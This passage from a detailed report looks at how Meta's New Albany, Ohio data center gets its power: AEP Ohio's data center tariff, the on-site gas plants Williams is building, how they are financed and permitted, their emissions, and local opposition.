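The commission ordered AEP Ohio to end the pause when the tariff took effect. Companies in the queue then had 45 days to request a formal study and pay a fee of $10,000 to $100,000. They had to own or lease their site, or hold an option on it. AEP Ohio grouped the requests by which new regional lines they would need and studied them in order of arrival as far as it could. It then offered contracts, which customers had 60 days to sign.

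New Project Media's *AEP Ohio touts 'right-sized load' as data center pipeline shrinks further* gives the results from a letter the utility sent to the commission in February 2026.

| Stage | All of AEP Ohio's territory | Central Ohio |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in the queue | More than 30,000 MW | Nearly all of it |
| Formal study requests | 13,023 MW at 36 sites | 9,808 MW |
| Signed contracts | 5,642 MW | 4,842 MW |

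AEP Ohio attributes the drop of more than 80% to the tariff. Zach Miller, who oversees the utility's work with data centers, said the new rules separate real projects from "tire kickers" (Tomich, 2026, *Has Ohio found a way to predict the power needs*). The Ohio Manufacturers' Association disputes the comparison. Its president, Ryan Ausberger, said the 30,000 MW figure was for the media and "never used as a load forecast for planning" (Evans, 2026, *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working, critics aren't buying it*).

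Both have a point. About 70% of the drop came at the first step, before AEP Ohio had offered anyone a contract under the new terms. Requiring a fee of at most $100,000 and proof of a site removed most of the requests, so many of them were probably speculative or duplicates. Ausberger is also right that the queue was not a forecast. In a document for PJM, AEP said it started from about 35 GW of requests, kept only customers that controlled their land and were ready to sign, and then counted 60% of the power they requested.

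AEP Ohio still has agreements for 17,861 MW of data center load, nearly twice the peak load of its whole system in 2023. Of that total, 12,219 MW predates the tariff. That amount is far above the 4,400 MW that Ali described, perhaps because it covers the whole territory and includes capacity that customers reserved for after 2030.

New Project Media breaks down the new contracts by region but not by company, so its figures don't show whether Meta signed one. AEP Ohio has told the commission that it must protect confidential customer information. The case record does not include the detailed transmission studies that Sidecat wanted.

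### Changes since the tariff

In August 2025, the manufacturers' energy group asked the commission to reconsider, according to the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Energy Weekly Briefing* (2025). It again argued that the tariff was discriminatory and that AEP Ohio hadn't proved a transmission shortage. The tariff remained in use, and in spring 2026 the commission approved a new rate structure for AEP Ohio with a minimum monthly charge for new data centers, according to The Times Leader's *PUCO takes steps to limit data center power cost increase* (2026).

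In August 2026, the commission also addressed data centers that return to AEP Ohio's default energy supply, an issue it had left out of the 2025 case. AEP Ohio must supply energy, at a price set by auction, to any customer that hasn't chosen another seller. If market prices rise above that price, a large data center could switch back to the default supply, and suppliers charge everyone more to cover that risk. PUCO announced that data centers must now give 180 days' notice before they return. AEP Ohio will then buy their energy separately and charge them the full cost. Federal regulators and PJM are working on wider rules for large users.

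None of these rules gets new lines built sooner. New contracts in central Ohio total 4,842 MW, slightly more than the load that AEP's planners expected would require three 765 kV lines. AEP Ohio projects that it will serve these customers by 2030, but contracts for projects that depend on regional lines include only a rough estimate of the date. Meta avoided this wait by having gas plants built on site.

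Cleanview expects Meta to connect the buildings beside those plants to the grid too, after its ten-year agreement with the plants' operator expires. The data center tariff would then probably apply to them. If Meta kept the gas plants running to reduce its demand from the grid, it would need equipment that could instantly cut the buildings' load by at least as much as the plants were producing. Without that equipment, the failure of a gas plant could suddenly shift up to 200 MW of demand onto AEP Ohio's lines.

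## The gas plants built beside the data center

Williams, a natural gas pipeline company based in Tulsa, Oklahoma, has built one gas plant for Meta at New Albany, is finishing a second and plans two more. It works through a subsidiary, Will-Power OH. The table gives each plant's output as it appears in the state siting case.

| Plant | Output | Siting decision | Planned start | Status in December 2026 |
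|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates South | 200 MW | Approved 9 June 2025 | Third quarter of 2026 | Operating |
| Socrates North | 200 MW | Approved 18 September 2025 | Fourth quarter of 2026 | Under construction |
| Socrates the Younger | 250 MW | Approved June 2026 | Third quarter of 2028 | Approved |
| NEO | 500 MW | Not yet made | Second half of 2028 | Pending |

The four gas plants together would supply 1,150 MW, and the older buildings can already draw about 440 MW from the grid, for a total of about 1.6 GW. The whole site would need about 1.2 GW if Meta's 1 GW figure refers to IT power, so Meta seems to be planning for more than 1 GW of computing at New Albany.

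### Socrates South and Socrates North

The Ohio Power Siting Board, which approves large power plants in the state, authorized Socrates South on 9 June 2025, according to the trade magazine POWER. The plant takes up 20 acres of a 740-acre campus owned by Sidecat, the Meta subsidiary that uses the plant's power, according to Gas Processing News' *OPSB approves construction of Licking County (U.S.) natural gas-fired power plant*. The plant is not connected to the grid. In Williams' *2Q 2026 Earnings Call* on 4 August 2026, chief executive Chad Zamarin said the plant had entered service the week before.

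Fisher and Abi-Nader (2026), in *Socrates South Shows the Benefits of Consumer-Regulated Electricity*, count 17 months from the first siting filing to operation, about three for permits and 14 for construction. They contrast this with 7.4 years for a typical gas project in PJM. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because projects in PJM's queue are waiting for permission to send power to the grid, which Socrates South can't do. Fisher and Abi-Nader advocate off-grid supply for large customers, but they take the construction dates from the board's filings.

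Socrates South has 30 generating units. Cleanview lists 15 turbines in three models and 15 gas-fueled Caterpillar piston engines, plus 45 battery containers. Socrates North has the same equipment on another 20 acres. The Reporting Project's *Williams energy company offers details of power plant* places Socrates North on Green Chapel Road, less than a mile west of the chip factory that Intel is building, and also lists eight small diesel generators. These are probably there to restart the plant after a complete shutdown, since it can't draw power from the grid.

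The Ohio Power Siting Board approved Socrates North with 30 conditions (*OPSB authorizes construction of Licking County power plant*, 2025). In March 2025, Williams planned to have the plant fully running by November 2026. Cleanview's satellite images from early May 2026 show 15 to 18 turbines on the site, seven of which looked complete. Williams (2026) reported in August that "phase two" of Socrates was on track for the fourth quarter. Meta had finished the tents beside the plant by then, so any delay at Socrates North would leave them idle.

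Williams first put the cost of the two plants at $1.6 billion. In its third-quarter 2025 results, Williams expanded the project by about $400 million, to $2 billion. That is $5 million for each megawatt it has promised Meta.

### Socrates the Younger and NEO

Socrates the Younger will occupy a larger site, 109 acres at Clover Valley Road and Harrison Road, according to Knox Pages' *OPSB authorizes construction of Licking County power plant* (2026). The board attached 36 conditions to its approval. Sidecat will use the power, and this plant won't connect to the grid either. In NoticeRegistry's *Notice of Proposed Major Utility Facility*, Williams schedules construction to start in the third quarter of 2026 and operation to start in the third quarter of 2028.

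The Younger is due around the time Epoch AI expects the last six tents at Prometheus to start running, so Meta may have built these tents about two years before it can power them.

The board approved 116 MW of batteries for the Younger, but the notice describes a 339 MW, 678 MWh battery. Both figures could refer to the same equipment, because 678 MWh would last two hours at 339 MW and nearly six hours at 116 MW. If they don't, Williams cut the battery's power by about two thirds before the board approved the plant.

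NEO would be the largest of the four. In May, Herrnstein, Borchers and Parram (2026), in *Neo Power Generation Facility, Case No. 26-0627-EL-BGN*, notified the board on Williams' behalf of a 500 MW gas plant with 260 MW of batteries in Jersey Township, which borders New Albany. The site is about 1.4 miles east of Socrates South, based on the approximate coordinates in Global Energy Monitor's *Neo Power Generation Facility*. Becker lists 27 turbines and four piston engines. If the engines are the same size as those at Socrates South, the turbines average about 25 MW each, compared with about 16 MW there.

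According to the letter to the board, construction of NEO will start in the first quarter of 2027 and operation in the second quarter of 2028. Williams has told investors that the plant will begin operating slightly later, in the second half of 2028. That seems more realistic, because under the letter's schedule, Williams would have little more time to build NEO than it needed for Socrates South, which is less than half the size.

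Williams had made its final investment decision on NEO by early May 2026 (DiChristopher and Staines, 2026), before it applied for approval. The board scheduled a public hearing for 6 October. By 25 November it had finished its hearings but had not ruled (Thomas, 2026). The board often decides cases on the third Thursday of the month, so it could rule on 17 December.

If the decision is delayed past 11 January, a board with different members may make it. Ohio's next governor, Amy Acton, takes office that day and will replace the agency directors who hold five of the board's seven voting seats. Acton campaigned on a conditional moratorium on data centers, although in her platform she also asked data centers to invest in their own generation.

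### Why Williams uses many small machines

The gas plants at New Albany are simple-cycle, which means they burn gas in a turbine and release the hot exhaust without using its heat. Most large modern gas plants are combined-cycle, and use the exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. Small simple-cycle turbines typically convert 35% to 40% of the energy in the gas into electricity, while a large new combined-cycle plant converts about 60%. The small turbines therefore burn roughly 50% to 70% more gas for the same output, and emit proportionally more carbon dioxide.

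Jaclyn Presnal, who heads Williams' power business, said in S&P Global's *Williams to use modular gas units in early data center power projects* (2026) that the company chose small units because they are quicker to install and because a plant with many of them can keep running when one breaks down. If a single combined-cycle plant has a fault, she said, "you can't deliver your full requirements at all." Data center customers ask Williams for power that is available 99.9% to 99.999% of the time, which allows from almost nine hours to about five minutes a year without full power.

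Small machines also start faster. Gas piston engines typically reach full output within a few minutes, and turbines the size of those at Socrates South take around ten. A combined-cycle plant needs an hour or more, and several hours after a long shutdown, because its boiler and steam turbine have to warm up gradually. Williams lists the engines at New Albany as "Fast Response" models. The batteries respond in less than a second, so they act first when a turbine fails or the load suddenly changes.

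Building in small units suits Meta's expansion because each group of tents adds only part of the final load. Presnal said a very large facility would probably need a combined-cycle plant eventually, but that the design doesn't make much sense for a project that grows in small stages. By that reasoning, a single 1,150 MW plant might have been better if Meta had needed all the power at once and could have waited for it. Such a plant would also have needed a backup of similar size or a grid connection.

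Williams is looking at ways to recover some of the lost heat. Presnal mentioned adding steam equipment to the smaller turbines, which would bring them closer to combined-cycle efficiency. None of the siting approvals for New Albany describes this equipment, and the extra cost would be easier to justify if the plants ran for much longer than ten years.

### Spare units and batteries

Customers on the grid share the cost of PJM's reserves. Socrates South has only its own generators, so it needs enough spare units to cover breakdowns and maintenance.

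The table compares two lists of the plant's equipment. Global Energy Monitor's *Socrates South Power Generation Project* draws on the air permit application, and Cleanview's list draws on the siting documents.

| Equipment | Units | Output in Cleanview's list | Output in Global Energy Monitor's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Titan 250 turbines | 3 | 67 MW | 46 MW (two units) |
| Titan 130 turbines | 9 | 140 MW | 153 MW |
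| Siemens SGT-400 turbines | 3 | 39 MW | 48 MW |
| Caterpillar 3520 engines | 15 | 30 MW | 37.5 MW |
| Total | 30 | 276 MW | 284.5 MW |

Global Energy Monitor's list skips one unit number and includes only two of the three Titan 250s. With the third, its total would be about 308 MW. Cleanview also gives a lower figure of 258 MW for the plant's output under its design weather conditions. Gas turbines produce less on hot days, when the air is thinner, so ratings for the same machines vary with the assumed temperature.

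Even on the lowest figure, the plant's capacity exceeds its promised output by 58 MW. It could lose two of its three largest turbines, which together produce about 45 MW, and still deliver 213 MW. If it lost all three, output would fall to 191 MW and Meta would have to reduce its load or drain the batteries.

A simplified example shows how much spare units help. Suppose each turbine is out of service 3% of the time and breakdowns are independent. A plant with a single large turbine would be without power for 11 days a year. A plant with 15 equal turbines would fall short at least slightly for 37% of the year if it needed all 15 to meet its load. If it needed only 12, it would fall short for about seven hours a year, which just meets the 99.9% standard.

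When a turbine breaks down, the batteries supply power until a spare starts. If a Titan 250 stops and its replacement takes ten minutes to start, the batteries must supply about 22 MW for that time, or less than 4 MWh. Presnal said Williams also uses them to protect its generators from the swings in power demand that AI training causes. Batteries alone can't replace spare turbines, because repairs can take days. The Younger's battery would run a 250 MW load for less than three hours, even with the 678 MWh capacity given in the legal notice.

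Williams can also keep more turbines running than the load requires, so that if one fails, the others can immediately make up the lost power. Epoch AI's infrared images from 31 August are consistent with this. Based on Cleanview's figures, the turbines running at Socrates South that day could produce roughly 170 MW. Epoch estimates that the four tents in use would need only about 125 MW, including cooling. The difference would cover the loss of any one turbine. But both figures are approximate, and the images don't show how much power each turbine was producing.

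A break in the gas supply would stop every turbine and piston engine at once, and a fault in the plant's controls or main switchgear could do the same. Extra turbines don't protect against these failures, so the 99.9% in the example is an upper limit unless the pipeline and electrical equipment also have backups. Williams has reserved space at each Socrates plant for a mobile turbine to use during outages, but that turbine would also need gas.

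### Why the published sizes differ

NEO's capacity is 500 MW in the siting case, but Williams and Global Energy Monitor give 682 MW, which Williams calls "installed capacity". The figures for Socrates the Younger differ in the same way. Argus Media's *Williams to supply gas, power to meet Ohio demand* (2026) gives 340 MW, while the board approved 250 MW.

| Plant | Output in the siting case | Larger published figure | Difference |
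|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates South | 200 MW | 276 MW | 38% |
| Socrates the Younger | 250 MW | 340 MW | 36% |
| NEO | 500 MW | 682 MW | 36% |

Spare generating units almost certainly explain all three gaps, because the gaps are so similar. Batteries don't explain them, because NEO's 260 MW of batteries would bring the total to 760 MW. The figure for Socrates South is the sum of Cleanview's unit ratings, and the other two are the sizes Williams has announced.

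Williams usually describes the two original Socrates plants by the capacity it has promised, which is lower than the installed total of more than 500 MW. Williams' *Socrates North and South Power Solution* (2025) gives a "committed generation capacity" of 400 MW, in line with the board's two approvals of 200 MW each. A figure of 440 MW for the pair matches neither the approvals nor the installed total, though it may reflect the $400 million expansion in 2025. The board is also considering an unrelated 440 MW gas plant near New Albany, so the two projects are easy to mix up.

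The lower figures are the right ones for estimating how much power Meta can rely on, because the four plants' total installed capacity of nearly 1,600 MW includes the spare machines.

### The contract and the investors

Williams builds, owns and operates the plants, and Sidecat buys all their output. The contract for the first two runs for ten years, and Cleanview reports an option to extend it. The Younger also has a ten-year agreement, according to Argus Media. Meta therefore doesn't have to hire people to run a power company, and Williams keeps the machines when the contract ends. Williams' trading business, Sequent, arranges the gas.

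Such a contract is riskier for the owner than one for a plant on the grid. If Meta stopped buying, Williams could not sell Socrates South's power to anyone else, because the plant has no line to other customers. Williams therefore relies on Meta's commitment to pay and needs to recover most of its investment before that commitment ends.

In 2026 Williams brought in other investors to share the cost. A group led by Blackstone's credit and insurance business, with the investment firms Apollo and KKR, agreed to invest $5.34 billion for 49% of five power projects. Davis Polk's *Williams $5.34 billion investment in Power Innovation JV from Blackstone* lists the projects as the Socrates pair (counted as one project), the Younger, NEO, and two plants elsewhere called Apollo and Aquila. Williams keeps 51% and control of operations.

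About $4.4 billion of the partners' money pays for 49% of construction, and Williams receives another $900 million. The $4.4 billion implies a total construction cost of about $9 billion. After counting the extra $900 million, Williams would pay about $3.7 billion, or 41% of the cost, for 51% of the ownership. John Porter, its chief financial officer, told investors that the cost of the partners' money is capped at 6.35%. From 2033, Williams can buy the partners out by paying whatever remains of their investment.

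In February, before announcing NEO, Williams put its investment in the other four projects at about $7.3 billion. Subtracting that from the $9 billion total for all five suggests that NEO will cost roughly $1.7 billion. This is probably too low, because the Socrates pair cost $2 billion and has less capacity than NEO. The two totals also may not cover the same expenses.

All five projects seem to serve Meta. New Project Media's *Williams to apply for 500 MW gas, 260 MW BESS project* links the Apollo plant to a Meta campus in northern Ohio. DiChristopher and Staines report that Williams is building on-site generation for Meta's data center at Eagle Mountain, Utah, and Aquila is also in Utah. The investors have therefore spread their money over several plants but still depend largely on one customer. Williams first announced a power project for a different customer on 2 December 2026.

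### The Aristotle pipeline

The plants get their gas through Aristotle, a pipeline that Williams is building to supply its power projects around New Albany. Presnal said the line is roughly 20 miles long and connects to two interstate pipelines owned by other companies. The gas comes from the Marcellus and Utica shale formations under Ohio and neighboring states.

The link to two interstate pipelines protects against the failure of either one, provided the other has enough gas to spare. It doesn't protect against a break in a section of Aristotle that all the plants share. The siting documents for Socrates South provide for two 24-inch gas pipes to the plant, which may reduce this risk near the site. Plants that depend on a pipeline also have less protection against supply interruptions than a reactor, which holds more than a year of fuel, or a data center with diesel tanks for its backup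 generators.

Williams finished the first phase of the Aristotle pipeline by May 2026, in time for Socrates South. The company deliberately built the pipeline larger than the first plants needed. Zamarin said the extra capacity would let Aristotle supply later projects in the same area, according to DiChristopher and Staines. Each new gas plant near the route is therefore cheaper and quicker to connect than the first, which helps explain why Meta has gone from two gas plants to four while its reactor projects are still at an early stage.

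### Gas plants that serve other sites

Several companies are building gas plants for data centers around New Albany, and some of the plants have similar names or the same developer. Counting all of them toward Prometheus would greatly overstate its supply.

The data center company EdgeConneX is developing the PowerConneX plants. The Ohio Power Siting Board agreed to a faster review of the first, a 120 MW plant in New Albany (*OPSB approves accelerated review of natural gas power plant*, 2025). It has also approved the second, PowerConneX New Albany 2, for 216 MW on eight acres of the same business park (*OPSB approves construction of Licking County behind-the-meter power plant*). The 440 MW PowerConneX III, like NEO, was awaiting a decision in late November. None of these plants is part of the Williams agreements with Meta.

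The board approved the 1,350 MW Fairfield Energy Center on 19 November. Thomas reports that the gas plant will supply a Vantage campus east of Columbus. Vantage is also building three of the data halls at Prometheus. Advanced Power, not Williams, is building the plant.

Williams is building the Apollo plant for Meta through the same Ohio subsidiary, which makes it easier to mistake for part of Prometheus. Apollo is in Wood County, near Bowling Green, roughly 100 miles northwest of New Albany. In February 2026 the Ohio Power Siting Board approved 350 MW of gas generation and about 120 MW of batteries there (*OPSB authorizes construction of Wood County power plant*, 2026). The customer in the board's case is Liames, whose data center is next to the plant. Apollo has no grid connection, so it can't send power to New Albany.

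### How temporary the gas is

The dates don't fit very well with the gas plants being an interim supply until the reactors are ready. A ten-year contract for Socrates South that began with operation in July 2026 would end in mid-2036. The Younger's contract would end in 2038, and so would NEO's if it also runs for ten years.

The nuclear projects are all due before then, the last of them by 2035. Even if all of them finish on time, the contracts for the first two gas plants will run about a year past the last reactor's due date. The contracts for the later two will run about three years past it, not counting any extension.

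Finishing the reactors won't by itself allow Meta to turn off the gas plants, because grid power can't reach the buildings beside the gas plants until AEP Ohio connects them. How long the gas plants run therefore depends more on the date of that connection than on when the first reactor is finished.

Williams appears to expect the plants to operate for longer than ten years. Porter told investors that the returns on the five projects didn't include the extra income Williams expects "well beyond" the main contract period. The right to buy out the other investors from 2033 would be worth more if the plants kept earning money after 2036. The turbines can last 20 to 30 years with regular overhauls, so the first contract could end less than halfway through their working lives.

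Argus Media reports that the agreements for two other Williams plants, Apollo and Aquila, grew from 10 years to 12.5. On 2 December 2026, Williams (2026) announced a 20-year agreement with a new customer for a 2.5 GW gas project in Texas. These contracts suggest that large technology companies increasingly see on-site gas as a lasting source of power, though they don't bind Meta at New Albany.

Presnal has described connecting plants like these to the grid as "an important part of the long-term strategy". Once connected, they could become backup for the data center or sell power to other customers during shortages. Pete DiSanto of Enchanted Rock, which sells on-site generators, told POWER that keeping such plants isolated wastes a chance to support the grid. His company would benefit from connecting them, but he has a point, since an isolated plant's spare turbines can't supply anyone else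 during a shortage.

If Meta could buy enough power from the grid, it might keep the gas plants but run the turbines only in emergencies, burning much less gas. Meta has an option to extend the Socrates contract but no known obligation to. Its choice will probably depend on the price of gas, the price of grid power and how much capacity AEP Ohio can offer by the time it decides.

Before the plants could sell power through the grid, Williams would need PJM to complete an interconnection study, which examines what a new plant needs before it can feed the grid. Connecting the buildings as customers would not meet this requirement. If Williams applied in 2027 and the process took the 7.4 years that Fisher and Abi-Nader cite, the plants could start selling in about 2034. PJM may become faster, but Williams would still have to start the process years before the first contract ends to have another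 buyer ready in 2036.

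## Air pollution, permits and local opposition to the gas plants

Each gas plant at New Albany needs two state approvals. The Ohio Power Siting Board decides whether Williams may build it, and the Ohio Environmental Protection Agency (Ohio EPA) limits what it may release into the air. The board has already approved Socrates the Younger, but in early December the air permits for that plant and NEO were still drafts. Ohio EPA scheduled hearings on them for 1 and 17 December, according to *Proposed Project*, the City of New Albany's question-and-answer page about the plants.

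### How Ohio EPA permits a gas plant

A company applies for a permit to install its equipment. Ohio EPA reviews the design, publishes a draft permit, takes comments and then decides whether to issue a final permit. After installation, the company tests the plant's emissions.

The review starts from the plant's potential to emit, which is the most it could release in a year given its design and any limits regulators can enforce. Unless the permit restricts fuel or running hours, the calculation assumes every unit runs at full output for all 8,760 hours of the year. Regulators can also use actual emissions, which the Ohio Administrative Code (2025) defines as the average yearly rate over 24 consecutive months, but a new plant has no operating record to measure. Assuming constant operation also stops a company from avoiding stricter rules by promising to use a plant lightly and then running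 it harder.

A presentation by ICAC (2025), a trade association for makers of pollution controls, gives the main permit thresholds. A plant that could emit more than 100 US tons (of 2,000 pounds each) of a regulated pollutant a year needs a federal Title V operating permit, which requires regular monitoring and reporting. In areas that meet federal air standards, plants above a second threshold face a much stricter review, called Prevention of Significant Deterioration (PSD). The company must install the best controls available for that particular plant and show how its emissions would affect the surrounding air.

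The PSD threshold is 100 tons for certain listed industries and 250 tons for others. The list includes large steam-electric plants, a category that generally covers combined-cycle gas plants because they make steam. Simple-cycle turbines like those at New Albany don't make steam, so the 250-ton threshold applies to them even though they burn more gas per MWh. Greenhouse gases alone can't trigger the review, because the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that a plant must first exceed the threshold for another pollutant.

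### What Socrates the Younger and NEO could emit

The emission figures in the public debate come from the plants' opponents. Save Ohio Parks' *Tell the Ohio EPA* (2026) gives the figures for the Younger, and Becker gives those for NEO.

| Pollutant, tons a year | Socrates the Younger | NEO |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen oxides | 148 | 243 |
| Carbon monoxide | 186 | 245 |
| Sulfur dioxide | 147 | 189 |
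| Particles | 104 | 197 |
| Volatile organic compounds | 101 | 173 |
| Greenhouse gases (CO2 equivalent) | 1,825,295 | 3,471,813 |

Only Ohio EPA's permits can confirm these numbers, but arithmetic can show whether they are plausible. Burning natural gas releases about 117 pounds of carbon dioxide per million British thermal units (BTU) of heat. If NEO emitted 3.47 million tons while producing 500 MW all year, it would be converting only 25% of the gas's energy into electricity, far too little for new turbines. At 682 MW, the capacity listed by Global Energy Monitor, the efficiency would be 34%, about right for small turbines. The greenhouse gas figure is therefore believable as a maximum, with the spare machines also running all year. If NEO supplied only its promised 500 MW, it would emit about 2.5 million tons a year. The Younger's figure is likewise consistent with its installed 340 MW,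 and at 250 MW it would emit about 1.3 million tons a year.

The particle figures for both plants work out to almost exactly the federal EPA's standard emission factor for gas turbines, 0.0066 pounds per million BTU. Williams probably calculated them from that factor instead of from tests on these models, so measured emissions could be higher or lower.

The figures for nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, are low for plants of this size. They correspond to roughly 2 to 3 parts per million in the exhaust, whereas turbines that rely on low-emission burners alone usually produce 9 to 25. Reaching that level normally requires selective catalytic reduction, which mixes ammonia into the exhaust and passes it over a catalyst that turns nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. Regular monitoring matters at least as much as the permit limit, because without a working catalyst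 NEO could emit roughly 1,000 tons a year even at 9 parts per million.

NEO's figures for nitrogen oxides and carbon monoxide are both within 3% of the 250-ton threshold. Companies often accept enforceable limits to stay just below it, and Williams has probably done so here. NEO's hazardous air pollutants, a separate group of toxic chemicals, total 20 tons, which is also below the 25-ton threshold for stricter federal rules.

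Together, the Younger and NEO plants could emit 391 tons of nitrogen oxides and 431 tons of carbon monoxide, well above the PSD threshold. Regulators treat plants as one source only if the plants share an operator and an industry and stand on adjacent land. Williams' subsidiary runs both plants, so the case for combining them depends mainly on whether their sites count as adjacent.

### The dispute over "best available technology"

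Ohio requires new sources to use the best available technology, separate from the federal PSD rules. Save Ohio Parks objects that the Younger's draft permit waives this requirement because each of the plant's 20 turbines and four piston engines would emit less than 10 tons of each pollutant a year. The group argues that Ohio EPA should apply the 10-ton threshold to the whole plant, which would emit 10 to 18 times that amount.

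On average, The Younger's units qualify for the exemption. The plant's 148 tons of nitrogen oxides come to about 6 tons per unit, and its carbon monoxide to about 8 tons. A single large turbine with the same total emissions would not qualify, so the rule favors plants made of many small machines. Williams has given other reasons for choosing small machines, mainly speed and reliability.

Even with the exemption, the Younger would probably have emission controls, because it could hardly meet its nitrogen oxide figure without a catalyst. Williams' *Socrates North Fact Sheet* (2025) promises "best-in-class" emission controls at the earlier plant, which is plausible if it uses similar equipment. The fact sheet also describes the turbines and engines as "high efficiency", which is harder to accept for a simple-cycle plant.

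### Carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour

The 962 MW Lordstown plant in northeastern Ohio is a good example of a modern combined-cycle plant. EPA's *Clean Energy Future* lists two turbines there, each able to burn 2,725 million BTU of gas an hour, and each with a burner that makes extra steam using up to 179 million BTU an hour. At full output, the plant would emit about 0.35 tons of carbon dioxide per MWh. The true average is probably slightly higher, because 962 MW is the plant's winter output before subtracting the power it uses itself.

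| Source of electricity | Tons of CO2 per MWh | Tons from 1 GW over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Socrates the Younger | 0.61 | 5.4 million |
| NEO | 0.58 | 5.1 million |
| Lordstown, combined-cycle | 0.35 | 3.1 million |
| PJM average, approximate | 0.4 | 3.5 million |

A constant gigawatt from turbines like NEO's would therefore emit about 2 million tons more a year than the same power from Lordstown. The real gap could be wider, because turbines are less efficient when they run at partial output as backup. The table also leaves out methane, a powerful greenhouse gas that leaks from wells and pipelines. Both kinds of gas plant contribute to these leaks, and the kind that burns more gas contributes more.

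PJM's average emissions rate is low for a grid that still burns coal because about a third of its electricity comes from nuclear reactors. But those reactors already run near full output, so if Meta drew another gigawatt from the grid today, PJM would call mostly on gas and coal plants. The extra emissions per megawatt-hour would be well above the average and perhaps close to those of the on-site turbines. Replacing the turbines with grid power would cut emissions much more if new clean plants were built to supply it.

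The four gas plants for Meta would emit roughly 6 million tons a year if they delivered their full promised output of 1,150 MW around the clock, assuming about 0.6 tons per MWh. Actual emissions should be lower because the data centers won't always use all of that power. The gap between actual and maximum emissions may be smaller than at a gas plant on the grid, which might emit only 40% to 50% of its permitted maximum because its output follows regional demand.

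### How Meta accounts for the emissions

In 2020 Meta set a goal of net-zero emissions across its value chain in 2030, meaning it would cut emissions and pay to remove as much as it still emitted. The value chain includes suppliers, so the goal covers the gas plants even though Williams owns them. All four plants should be running by 2030, and most of the new reactors in Meta's agreements are due later.

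The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the accounting standard most large companies use, separates a company's direct emissions from those of the electricity it buys. Williams would normally report the turbines' exhaust as direct emissions, while Meta would report the same exhaust under purchased electricity.

Companies report emissions from purchased electricity in two ways. The location-based figure reflects the plants that physically supply a site or its local grid. The market-based figure reflects contracts and certificates for clean power, including power generated elsewhere. Meta's claim of 100% clean and renewable energy rests on the market-based figure, which could be very low for Prometheus no matter how much gas the turbines burn.

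Contracts for clean power elsewhere can't reduce the nitrogen oxides or particles over New Albany, and they help the climate only if they lead to clean generation that wouldn't otherwise exist.

In October 2025 the organization behind the Greenhouse Gas Protocol proposed a stricter rule under which companies would match their electricity use hour by hour with clean power from a grid that could deliver it. Meta would then struggle to claim reactor output for buildings that have no grid connection.

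### What residents object to

Opposition has grown as the number of plants has risen. More than 50 people filled the siting board's hearing on NEO on 6 October, according to Miller's *Public hearing on another gas-fired power plant for a data center* (2026). About 25 spoke, and at least 20 of them opposed the plant on environmental grounds. At a city council meeting on 3 November, 11 people raised the gas plants and 65 to 70 attended, according to a count by attendees published on The Ground Rules, a residents' campaign site. Save Ohio Parks' *Eight ways to stand up for public land, stand against polluting gas* (2026) reported that another group, New Albany Protects, had called a community meeting for 30 November.

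Save Ohio Parks complains that the siting board approved the Younger without a public notice or hearing. The claim about notice seems to be wrong, because Williams published a legal notice. But a notice gives residents far less chance to question a plan than a hearing like the one the board held on NEO.

Opponents also object that the state reviews the plants one at a time. The City of New Albany answers that Ohio EPA models each new application on top of the existing ones, then compares the combined pollution with federal air standards. PSD rules also limit how far air quality may worsen from a baseline, set in New Albany by Intel's permit for its chip factory. Each new plant can therefore leave less room for emissions from the next. This answers part of the objection, but the 250-ton threshold still applies to each plant separately, and the modeling does not address greenhouse gases.

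Residents near Bowling Green raised similar concerns about Apollo, the gas plant Williams is building for Meta there. BG Independent News reported that one resident asked Ohio EPA for constant monitoring of both the plant and the data center, which will have its own diesel generators. A permit review that covers only the gas plant can miss pollution from the data center.

Noise is harder to trace to the gas plants. *The Residents Forced to Choose Amid Ohio's Tech Boom* (Cleland and Dutta, 2026) reports on a visit to Karen Bucher, who lives in a loop of 37 homes near New Albany and says noise keeps her and her husband awake. Meta's, Amazon's and Microsoft's data centers and construction sites surround the homes, along with Intel's factory. Meta's land lies directly to the north and east. The residents expect to sell and leave within a year. Their experience shows the combined burden of the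 building boom, but it doesn't establish that the turbines cause the noise.

### The residents' health estimate

The Ground Rules has published its own estimate of deaths linked to fine particles from the seven gas plants planned or built around New Albany, including the four for Meta. Fine particles can reach deep into the lungs and travel hundreds of miles. Researchers usually make such estimates by modeling how much each plant would raise exposure, then applying the increase in risk found in large health studies. A tiny increase in each person's risk can add up to a number of deaths across millions of people.

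According to the site, its result is a statistical figure spread across Ohio and other states and describes "no person or place", so it doesn't predict how many people in New Albany will die. The estimate also assumes that the plants run at full output all year. If that includes spare machines, the assumption overstates NEO's fuel use by more than a third compared with a constant 500 MW. Uncertainty about particle emissions could also make the estimate too high or too low. The estimate does account for harm from pollution within the legal limits, which a permit review can miss.

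### How officials have responded

State leaders have emphasized electricity supply. In the Ohio Power Siting Board's announcement that it had approved Socrates North, Governor Mike DeWine called the plant "a great example" of bringing generation online quickly for energy-intensive industries while helping to protect consumers from higher costs. By law, the board must also find that a plant has the minimum adverse environmental impact, considering the available technology, alternatives and costs. Under that test, it is debatable whether Williams should have chosen a combined-cycle design.

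The city says it has no power to approve or reject the plants, and that its influence is mostly over layout, buffers and noise. It has joined siting cases as a party and persuaded the board to make the city's planning and zoning standards binding on developers. It asked Ohio EPA to move the 1 December hearing, which clashed with a council meeting, but the agency refused.

New Albany also gains tax revenue from the plants. Because an outside company owns them, their equipment is taxable at the full local rate, without the abatements available to other development. The city says the plants bring in more revenue per acre than any previous use of its business park, and that some of the money goes to schools and townships. Even so, the city has stopped approving new annexation and zoning requests for data centers. This may not stop Meta, which has proposed a data center in western Licking County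 that NEO would power.

In a December 2026 letter to residents, the city council said it had directed staff to take five actions, including hiring an environmental consultant and planning an air quality monitoring network. It also promised a commission to study data centers. The letter gives no dates or budgets, according to The Ground Rules, which calls for the council to adopt the measures in a public vote. Ohio EPA already has a monitor at New Albany High School, but a wider network could show how pollution varies between neighborhoods. The network would be most useful if it started before the Younger and NEO plants, giving the city baseline readings.

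Ohio EPA will take spoken and written comments on NEO's air permit at the hearing in Pataskala on 17 December, and written comments until 11:59 p.m. on 20 December. Comments about emission limits, testing and monitoring have the best chance of changing the permit, because the agency can't reject the plant simply because it emits carbon or because residents would prefer another source of power.

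## Vistra: buying the output of reactors that already run

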